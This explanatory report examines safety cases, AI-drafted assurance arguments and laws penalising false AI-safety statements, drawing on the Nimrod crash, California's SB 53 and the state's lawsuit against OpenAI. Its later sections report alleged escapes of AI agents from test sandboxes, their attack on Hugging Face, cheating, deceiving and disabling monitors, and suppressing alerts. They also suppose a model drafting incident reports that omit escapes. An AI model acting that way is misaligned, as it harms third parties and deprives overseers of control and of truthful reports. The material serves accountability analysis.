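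The EU AI Act's rules on notified bodies and most of its penalties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under a delay that EU legislators agreed in 2026, the obligations that give notified bodies most of their work begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, including biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The fines do not go to injured people, and the Act does not give them a right to sue a notified body. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Someone harmed by a wrongly certified system will therefore depend on national law, as Schmitt did, and the outcome may again differ between courts in Paris and Nuremberg. The insurance makes it more likely that a successful claimant will be paid.

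The Act guards better against auditors who do not test than against clients who hide things. When a notified body reviews an AI system's technical documentation, it can demand the provider's training and test data, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It must also audit the provider's quality system periodically. But the Act's audit procedure does not require unannounced visits, which the EU made compulsory for medical devices after PIP. An AI provider that knows the date of an audit could show the notified body one version of its model and sell another.

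## The Nimrod safety case and experiments with AI-drafted safety cases

PIP hid its industrial silicone from TÜV Rheinland. Problems were easier to find in the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, because the manufacturer's own work still classed many hazards as open. The independent adviser still approved the work, without reading the reports.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

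On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when its crew received fire and smoke warnings. The cabin lost pressure within a minute, according to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech by the barrister who investigated the loss for the British government. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. They could not reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no automatic extinguishers.

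An RAF inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably collected in a bay beside a fuel tank and caught fire on a very hot air duct. The manufacturers had created this danger in three steps, fitting the first duct in about 1969, connecting a second in about 1979, and adding permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, an incident that Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The government published his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), three years after the crash.

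### What the safety case left unfinished

Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, identified and assessed the hazards. A Ministry of Defence project team managed the work and dealt with the remaining hazards. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

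Haddon-Cave criticised all three in the review's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot ducts, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes Haddon-Cave's view that one BAE manager cared most about "producing an impressive-looking set of reports on time".

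The ministry's team put a fairly junior employee in charge. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully before signing off the work, and it later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the key handover meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

Most of the people involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have challenged that assumption, but *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that none of them helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk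 and prevented the loss.

### Who answered for it

The ministry admitted liability soon after the RAF inquiry, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Welcome Admission Liability Following Nimrod Crash*. It later paid the families compensation. BBC News' *Families of Nimrod crash victims receive compensation* reported that a newspaper put the amount at about £15 million and that some claims were still open.

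The consequences for individuals were much lighter. Haddon-Cave named ten people: five from the ministry, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. The Independent reported that the defence secretary told Parliament two RAF officers had moved to posts with no safety duties. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that RAF police had spent more than a year investigating Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, and that he might face a court martial. Baber never faced disciplinary action.

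Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* draws on a book by Trish Knight, whose son died in the crash, to explain why the investigation failed. Investigators told her family that Baber had answered "no comment" to every question and that BAE's staff had sent identical letters declining to help. The investigators saw no realistic prospect of a conviction. BAE replied that its employees had no legal obligation to take part. It had earlier said in response to the review that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

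The largest change was to regulation. The ministry set up an independent safety regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

### How a safety case can fail without a false sentence

Haddon-Cave found the Nimrod safety case "riddled with errors", and BAE misled its customer at the handover. But correcting every factual error would not have saved the aircraft. The safety case correctly recorded H73 as open, and the further work that BAE recommended was necessary.

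A safety case can mislead even when every sentence in it, including its main conclusion, is true. In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave cited a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, about diagrams that claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". If the engineers overlook a hazard, it is not an "identified" one, so the claim stays true even if that hazard makes the aircraft dangerous.

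The Nimrod failure fits poorly under American statutes on false statements, which did not apply to this British aircraft. Under *SuperValu*, a court would ask what the signatory believed. An officer who sincerely thought that 30 years of flying had proved the Nimrod safe was badly wrong, but it would be hard to show that he knew it. "Tolerable" is also a judgement about risk, which is harder to prove false than a count of nozzles. Nobody could be shown to have concealed a hazard that no one had thought of.

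*Escobar*'s rule on half-truths would apply to the handover meetings, because BAE presented the work as complete without disclosing the open hazards. BAE might have answered, as Aerojet Rocketdyne did, that its customer knew enough to object. The ministry had the reports but did not read them carefully. That seems a poor excuse for deliberately misleading a customer, though it could weaken a claim that the ministry relied on what BAE told it.

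Other laws fit better. A rule like the NRC's, which requires information to be complete as well as accurate, covers an omission regardless of what the signatory believed. A contract can require the manufacturer to assess every hazard. Negligence law compares conduct with what careful engineers would have done, which is close to what Haddon-Cave did when he criticised people mainly for planning and supervising badly and not reading the documents.

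### From quizzes about GPT-4 to Baidu's driving software

Much of the research on AI-drafted safety cases uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing the argument as a tree. The top box holds the main claim, lower boxes hold supporting claims, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. In 2023, researchers began prompting GPT-4 to write safety cases in this notation.

Some early tests were closer to exams on the notation. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a critical review of this research, found four studies that quizzed a model. One group asked 13 questions about the notation, such as how many elements a diagram has, and set six small drafting tasks. As the review points out, the answers to the questions are in manuals publicly available online. A model can therefore get full marks without any knowledge of aircraft.

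Other studies check whether a model can reproduce an existing human-written safety case. This is a harder test, but it treats the human version as correct. A model scored against BAE's work on the Nimrod would have earned the highest mark by copying it, including leaving H73 open, and would have lost points for assessing that hazard properly.

Researchers have since moved to more realistic systems and given the models more structure. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang applied the idea to the Chinese company Baidu's software for self-driving cars. They start from patterns, which are reusable templates for a safety argument, and rewrite each one as a set of logical rules. The model then fills it in with the details of the system. Odu, Belle and colleagues studied this step more generally in *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using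 large language models* (2025).

A pattern makes it harder to leave out a standard part of the argument. If the pattern for a driving system calls for a claim about the data used to train its camera software, an empty box shows that the claim is missing. Patterns come from earlier systems, though. A pattern for aircraft would surely mention fire, but only someone who studied the Nimrod's own drawings could learn that overflowing fuel might reach a particular duct.

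### An agent that searches the company's documents

A newer experiment used real company documents. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and manufacturers of many such products assess their own compliance. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitor with sensors and a camera. The agent wrote assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security.

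The agent starts with one legal requirement and a short description of the product. It searches the manufacturer's design documents, test reports and audit records, and uses what it finds to guide further searches. When it judges that it has enough, it writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. Its instructions require it to state any gaps explicitly. The researchers ran the model on local computers, so the manufacturer's confidential files did not go to an outside AI company.

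The agent produced 70 assurance cases covering seven requirements. They contained 356 pieces of evidence, of which 307 (86 per cent) pointed to a source in the company's files. The other 49 give an engineer a list of gaps to investigate. Ikhwantri and colleagues state that this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. The 307 references came from only 42 sources, an average of about seven per source, so an error in one source could affect several pieces of evidence.

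The researchers also trained a small language model to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. They tested it on 24 items from an independent auditor's records, and the best version judged about 21 correctly (88 per cent). With so few items, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 95 per cent.

How they trained the checker matters more. They created examples of unsupported claims by pairing evidence with unrelated claims. This can teach a program that a fuel report does not support a claim about the radio. To catch the mistake over H73, the program would have to recognise that evidence about the relevant duct was too weak to justify the word "Tolerable".

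PATROLIoT's product owner then reviewed a sample of the checker's answers and agreed that only 42 per cent of those from its best version were technically correct. This figure is rough because the reviewer could also answer "unsure" and was one of the paper's authors. A separate AI judge agreed with 25 per cent. For a second checker, the AI judge agreed with 33 to 39 per cent of the answers, but the product owner agreed with only 17 to 25 per cent. A company that used the AI judge to choose between the two checkers would therefore have chosen the one its own expert rated lower.

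### AI as reviewer and critic

Reviewing a long safety case is tedious. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions an air traffic control safety case that can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Human reviewers who struggle to find the argument in so much material may end up checking the presentation instead, so help from software would be welcome.

Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, put the rules into prompts, and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest and GPT-4.1 second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found some real problems but also reported some that didn't exist, and some comments were too generic to help. Yu and colleagues concluded that human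 reviewers were still necessary. All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably write better reviews, but they would still need the documents behind the safety case to check whether the evidence is true.

A more promising use may be to have AI argue against the safety case. Engineers call a reason to doubt part of an argument a defeater. Ikhwantri and colleagues describe two systems, one of them called CoDefeater, that use language models to suggest defeaters for engineers to consider. There are two main kinds, which the Nimrod illustrates well. Take the claim that the hot ducts were safe because the aircraft had flown for 30 years:

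- A **rebuttal** offers evidence that the claim is false, such as the duct that ruptured in November 2004.
- An **undercutting defeater** attacks the link between the evidence and the claim. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so flights before then could not show that it was safe.

A model given the maintenance records and the aircraft's history might well have suggested both. It could also do the same for every other claim, which a tired committee would not. But if a tool raises ten objections to each of 200 claims, the engineers have 2,000 to answer. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and a long list of machine-made objections could easily repeat the problem.

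### What the scores leave out

None of these measures tests directly whether the system is safe:

| Measure | What a high score shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on the notation | The model knows how to draw the diagram | Every claim about the system |
| Similarity to an expert's version | The model reproduces the expert's argument | The expert missed a hazard |
| Share of evidence with a source | A reader can find the document | The document is outdated, or too weak to support the claim |
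| Ratings of an AI's review | The comments are clear and informative | The review overlooks the worst hazard |

The measures are still useful because a safety case whose evidence points to real files is easier to check than one without sources, and its gaps are easier to see. But a company could improve all four scores without changing the product. Ikhwantri and colleagues similarly note that reaching a higher level in security requires changes in practice, and that refining the assurance case is not enough.

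In a better experiment, researchers would plant serious flaws in unpublished safety cases and count how many an AI found and how many false alarms it raised. They would also test whether engineers who used the AI caught more flaws than engineers who did not. The Nimrod safety case would make a poor test because models have probably been trained on accounts of the crash and would therefore check the duct.

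### Does AI make another Nimrod more likely?

The Nimrod team already had plenty of documentation. Haddon-Cave described military safety cases that consultants padded to justify their invoices and that secretaries had sometimes prepared. He called the result "paper safety". AI makes such documents much cheaper to produce and better written, so readers can no longer recognize them by their poor writing.

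AI could also hide the gaps that showed BAE's work was unfinished. Between 40 and 70 per cent of the hazards remained open or unclassified (the two groups overlapped, since H73 was in both), which a careful reader of the reports could have noticed. A drafting tool told to complete the safety case might instead write a plausible paragraph for each open hazard. For H73, it could cite the Nimrod's 30 years of service, link the claim to a genuine flying record, and score well on traceability.

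Repetition does not make software less thorough, however, and some of the necessary checks are simple. A short script could have counted the open hazards and blocked the sign-off page until none remained. AI could also have compared the hazard list with incident reports, and might have connected the ruptured duct of November 2004 to H73 four months before the safety case was finished. It could not have supplied what crews and mechanics knew but had never written down.

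Checking every hazard helps only if somebody has to act on the result. QinetiQ's staff did not read BAE's reports, and they might not have read an AI's warnings about them either. Easier drafting therefore seems likely to make this kind of failure more common in an organisation that already assumes its product is safe. AI review could reduce the risk if an unresolved serious hazard blocks the signature and only a named engineer can lift the block, by giving written reasons.

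*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a design with a block of this kind. A language model drafts the argument, and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to accept it. The program rejects any claim that has no evidence, unless the draft labels the claim as an assumption for a person to approve. It also checks that the evidence comes from an authorised source, that all the required steps are present, and that no claims directly contradict each other. These rules would stop a draft with no evidence about H73, but not one that cited weak evidence. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking a claim to a source does not make it correct.

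### Records that would show who checked what

Moghaddam's design also keeps a provenance record, a history of how each part of the argument came about. For anything an AI wrote, the record lists the model version, the prompt version, the documents the system retrieved and any changes a person made. An auditor could use it to find out which model drafted a claim and who approved it.

A court would need somewhat more than this to investigate a case like the Nimrod's:

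- **The history of each hazard.** It should show who changed H73 to "Tolerable", when, and on what evidence.
- **The evidence as it was at the time.** A link to a file is of little use if someone has since edited the file.
- **Earlier drafts and rejected objections.** If an AI warned about the duct and an engineer dismissed the warning, the engineer's reasons matter.
- **What each reviewer received and opened.** This would cover the outside adviser as well as the company's staff.
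- **The settings of the tools.** Someone may have switched off a warning or excluded the maintenance records from the search.

Such records would matter most when witnesses will not talk, as happened in the RAF investigation. They would also help with the problem in *Science Applications*, where the court would not combine what different employees knew. If the history shows that one manager read the warning about H73 and changed H73's status an hour later, the court would not need to combine several employees' knowledge.

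The records are better evidence of neglect than of care. If the adviser's account never opened a report, he almost certainly did not read it through that account and would have to explain how else he had seen it. But he may also have opened a report without reading it, so written reasons for each decision are stronger evidence of care.

A company may be reluctant to keep a detailed history that could later be used against it, so a regulator that wants one will probably have to require it. The regulator could also take a copy on the day of signing, which would make it difficult to alter a hazard's history after an accident.

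## California v. OpenAI and the laws on false statements about frontier AI

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish statements about safety, and has penalised false ones. But when the state sued OpenAI that November for misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, it used much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

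### What SB 53 requires

According to O’Melveny’s *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, the act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year
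- publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment
- regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services its assessment of the risk from using its own models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count. A developer whose AI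 agents hack another company without hurting anyone may therefore have nothing to report.

The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

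A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the act even if it thought it was complying.

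### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned "knowingly" false or materially misleading statements, so the state would have had to prove what someone at the company knew. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the text much closer to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Clause | California's SB 53 | New York's bill as passed in 2025 | New York's act as amended |
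|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Catastrophic risk, its management and compliance with the framework | Documents the law requires, including omissions from them | Modelled on California's |
| State of mind | Honest and reasonable statements are exempt | The developer must have spoken "knowingly" | Modelled on California's |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

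The word "knowingly" would have made it harder to penalise a false AI-drafted report that nobody had read. New York accepted lower fines in exchange for a ban that is probably easier to enforce. It kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### An honest mistake may not be a reasonable one

*SuperValu* established that a court applying the False Claims Act asks what the defendant believed. SB 53 protects a statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. A sincere but careless developer can therefore avoid liability under the False Claims Act and still violate SB 53. Neither law protects a developer that thought its statement was false at the time and found a reasonable interpretation later.

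Suppose a large developer has an AI tool write its risk summary for the Office of Emergency Services. The incident log lists 60 cases in which agents left their test environment. The tool's template counts only closed investigations, so the draft reports a total of 20, and an executive signs it believing that number. If the company were claiming federal money, the executive's sincere belief would probably defeat a suit under the False Claims Act. Under SB 53, the company would probably have to show that it was reasonable to sign without comparing the draft with the log, which would be difficult because the comparison would take only a few minutes.

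The company would have a much better defence if an engineer had checked the log but the log was incomplete, perhaps because an agent had disabled the monitor that fed it. SB 53 does not specify how much checking is enough. The rulings on lawyers' AI-written briefs, which also use an objective standard, suggest that a signatory must at least verify facts that are easy to look up.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

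The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its newest coding model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards OpenAI applies at each risk level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating that framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

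OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It included this explanation in the safety report that accompanied the model. Its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy, and its tests had shown none.

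Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

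The accusation that OpenAI broke its framework is the simplest to bring under SB 53, because the company's good faith would not matter. A court would have to decide what the framework required. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A published framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning has some force here, since OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified the wording before the release.

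A second possible violation is OpenAI's statement that it complied. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, the statement was false, but OpenAI could still rely on the good-faith exception. It published its interpretation with the model, before any accusation, which helps its case. Internal records from before the release would be better evidence. If engineers had been building the missing safeguards in January because they thought the framework required them, the claim of ambiguity would look like an excuse. OpenAI would have a fair defence if the Safety Advisory Group had always read the condition as the company now does.

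OpenAI's statement about autonomy is the hardest to challenge. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in the tests, which could be true even if the tests missed capabilities the model had. The statement might reassure readers more than it should, but OpenAI had also admitted the limits of its tests.

The safeguards themselves were probably material, since a regulator would want to know whether a model capable of serious hacking had protections against deception and sabotage. OpenAI's best answer is that the safeguards would have made little difference for a model that could not work alone for long.

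California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, because the act allows only the attorney general to sue for penalties.

### The lawsuit of 16 November 2026

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking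 for the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Bonta's accusations about OpenAI's safety statements are allegations, and no court has tested them. He alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with three assurances:

- It monitored its models robustly.
- Its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests models, were secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage.
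- It kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI in fact removed protections from models during testing, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also claims that the models cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

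The state brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which means interference with a right that a whole community shares. The nuisance claim does not depend on a false statement, so it could succeed even if a judge found every assurance too vague to be misleading. But OpenAI might argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a public right. Against that, Bonta argues that future attacks could reach almost anything that relies on a computer or the internet.

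The complaint's caption and introduction do not name SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case, because a plaintiff can prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law by showing a breach of another law. The Unfair Competition Law also has advantages for the state over SB 53. It covers statements unrelated to catastrophic risk. It treats a practice as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state does not need to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, and an honest and reasonable belief is not a complete defence, as it is under SB 53.

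Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But in a 1973 false-advertising case about encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court held that the number of violations depended on how many people had received the misrepresentations. If a court counted the same way here, and a million people had read one misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, though judges can set far lower penalties. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

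### More than 80 incidents, 27 disclosed

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that outside researchers had also found fewer than 80.

This difference does not by itself make OpenAI's disclosures false. A list of 27 incidents is accurate if OpenAI presented it as a selection, though it is a half-truth of the kind in *Escobar* if readers would have taken it as complete. The two totals may also use different definitions, since a company might count an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page as a loss of control but not think it worth publishing. OpenAI could also argue that it was still working through the rest, because the public total was still rising. It had published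 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

The state could answer that OpenAI already had the larger number when it chose what to publish. To decide, a court would need to know when the company confirmed each incident and how it worded each disclosure. If OpenAI had confirmed 80 incidents by September but described 27 as "the incidents we have found", that would be strong evidence of deception.

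These details are hard to obtain, which the state also complains about. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI returned mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of "stonewalling". Yet by the state's own account, the figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI, so the company volunteered at least one damaging fact.

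OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). In a fuller statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office and that, since the attack, it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

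These replies concern what happened after July and what other companies do, not whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. Similar incidents at other labs may suggest that such models are difficult to contain, but if so, OpenAI should have been more careful about promising constant oversight.

The case is at its first stage, and OpenAI's formal answer may not be due until mid-December or later, because California gives a defendant 30 days from receiving a complaint to respond. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter six days after filing.

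### Can a vague safety promise be false?

American courts call a claim "puffery" if it is too vague or boastful for a reasonable person to rely on. "We take safety seriously" is an example, since almost no fact could disprove it. OpenAI can argue that "robust" is also puffery, because the word does not specify what the monitoring should detect or how quickly.

The other assurances are easier to check. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, and hundreds of its agents attacked another company for more than two days without anyone at OpenAI noticing, the promise looks false on any ordinary reading. A claim that sandboxes would contain the models is also fairly specific, though OpenAI could argue that it was describing a design, not guaranteeing a result. The exact wording and date of each statement will matter. A description of current practice is false if the practice was different, but a promise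 about the future is usually fraudulent only if the company never intended to keep it.

Even an opinion can mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about statements to investors, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a company could mislead investors by saying it believes its conduct is lawful if it had never consulted a lawyer, because they would assume it had some proper basis for its opinion. The Court was interpreting a securities statute, but the reasoning fits safety claims well. A developer that calls its monitoring "robust" implies that someone has tested it. If nobody had, or if tests had shown that the monitoring missed escaping agents, the claim would be misleading even though "robust" is a vague word.

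Vague frameworks still give companies some protection, and SB 53 may encourage them. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because the framework tied particular safeguards to a particular level of risk. Had OpenAI promised "appropriate safeguards" for dangerous models, the accusation would have had little basis. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain subjects but lets the developer choose most of the commitments. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the act's demands as little more than adopting a voluntary plan and being honest about it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives companies a reason to make their next frameworks less precise.

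The attorney general could reduce that incentive by asking precise questions, such as how many minutes pass before a person sees an alert. A false answer to a question like that is much harder to defend as puffery.

### Who relied on the assurances?

A plaintiff suing for ordinary fraud has to prove reliance, meaning that someone believed the false statement and acted on it. Florida took on that burden in June 2026 when it included a fraudulent misrepresentation claim in its suit over ChatGPT, described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California's attorney general does not have to prove reliance under the Unfair Competition Law.

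This helps the state because the main victim may not have relied on OpenAI's assurances. Hugging Face suffered an outside attack that would have happened even if it had never read them. OpenAI's customers read some of the assurances, but many would have bought their subscriptions anyway, since they cared about the finished product and not about how the company contained experimental models. OpenAI could therefore argue that the assurances were immaterial to them.

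The state can reasonably answer that one of its allegations might well matter to a business that sends OpenAI confidential documents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state alleges that agents gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems, including the one that stores passwords and keys. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

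Bonta himself is the clearest candidate for someone who relied on OpenAI's commitments. In 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring, under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If he would have refused to clear the restructuring without those commitments, they were material to an official decision, much as *Escobar* requires for payments. A breach of a signed agreement would also be easier to define than a misleading blog post. But the state would need to show that OpenAI broke a particular term, and an attack on another company does not prove that the committee failed to meet or review the model.

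### What OpenAI's own research told it

According to the complaint, OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state treats the warnings as evidence that OpenAI knew the danger. OpenAI could argue that they were disclosure, since a company that repeatedly tells the public its models may misbehave is not hiding that possibility. Both positions can be right, because a warning that models may try to escape does not disclose that the barriers around them are weak, and an assurance that the barriers are strong may lead readers to discount the warning.

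NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If those researchers had raised the problem before July, and the people who wrote the assurances knew, the state would have evidence similar to the warning MORSECORP received from a consultant about its security score. The admission would prove much less if the researchers reached their view only afterwards.

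Some of the state's other evidence came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July. Boone reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report published a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. These may show that the danger was real, but they are evidence of OpenAI's knowledge only for statements it made after those discoveries.

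Four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups filed a complaint that made broader use of developers' warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and uses their own statements to argue that they know they cannot reliably control their systems. It quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements are good evidence that the companies knew what kind of harm to guard against, but weak evidence that they knew a particular safeguard had failed. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property.

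Both suits could discourage developers from publishing research about their models' faults. SB 53 limits that risk if courts apply its exception sensibly, since a developer that accurately describes a fault it finds has not made a false statement. The research creates legal risk for the developer when its public assurances contradict the findings.

The requirement that a belief be reasonable also affects how far a developer can rely on AI to write its risk reports. Suppose a company has found that its model sometimes conceals misbehaviour from monitors. It then asks the same model to read the incident log and draft the summary for the Office of Emergency Services, and the draft omits three escapes. An executive who signs the draft may sincerely believe it, but that belief would be hard to call reasonable when the company's own research gave a specific reason to check. A person could compare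 the draft with records the model could not edit, such as the network provider's logs, and sign only once the two agreed.

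## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

When an executive checks an AI-drafted risk summary against the incident log, the company is still reviewing its own work. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to pay an outsider to review that work as well. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require this.

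### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) resembles California's SB 53 in most respects, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the exception for honest and reasonable statements. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, reports on new models and false statements. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

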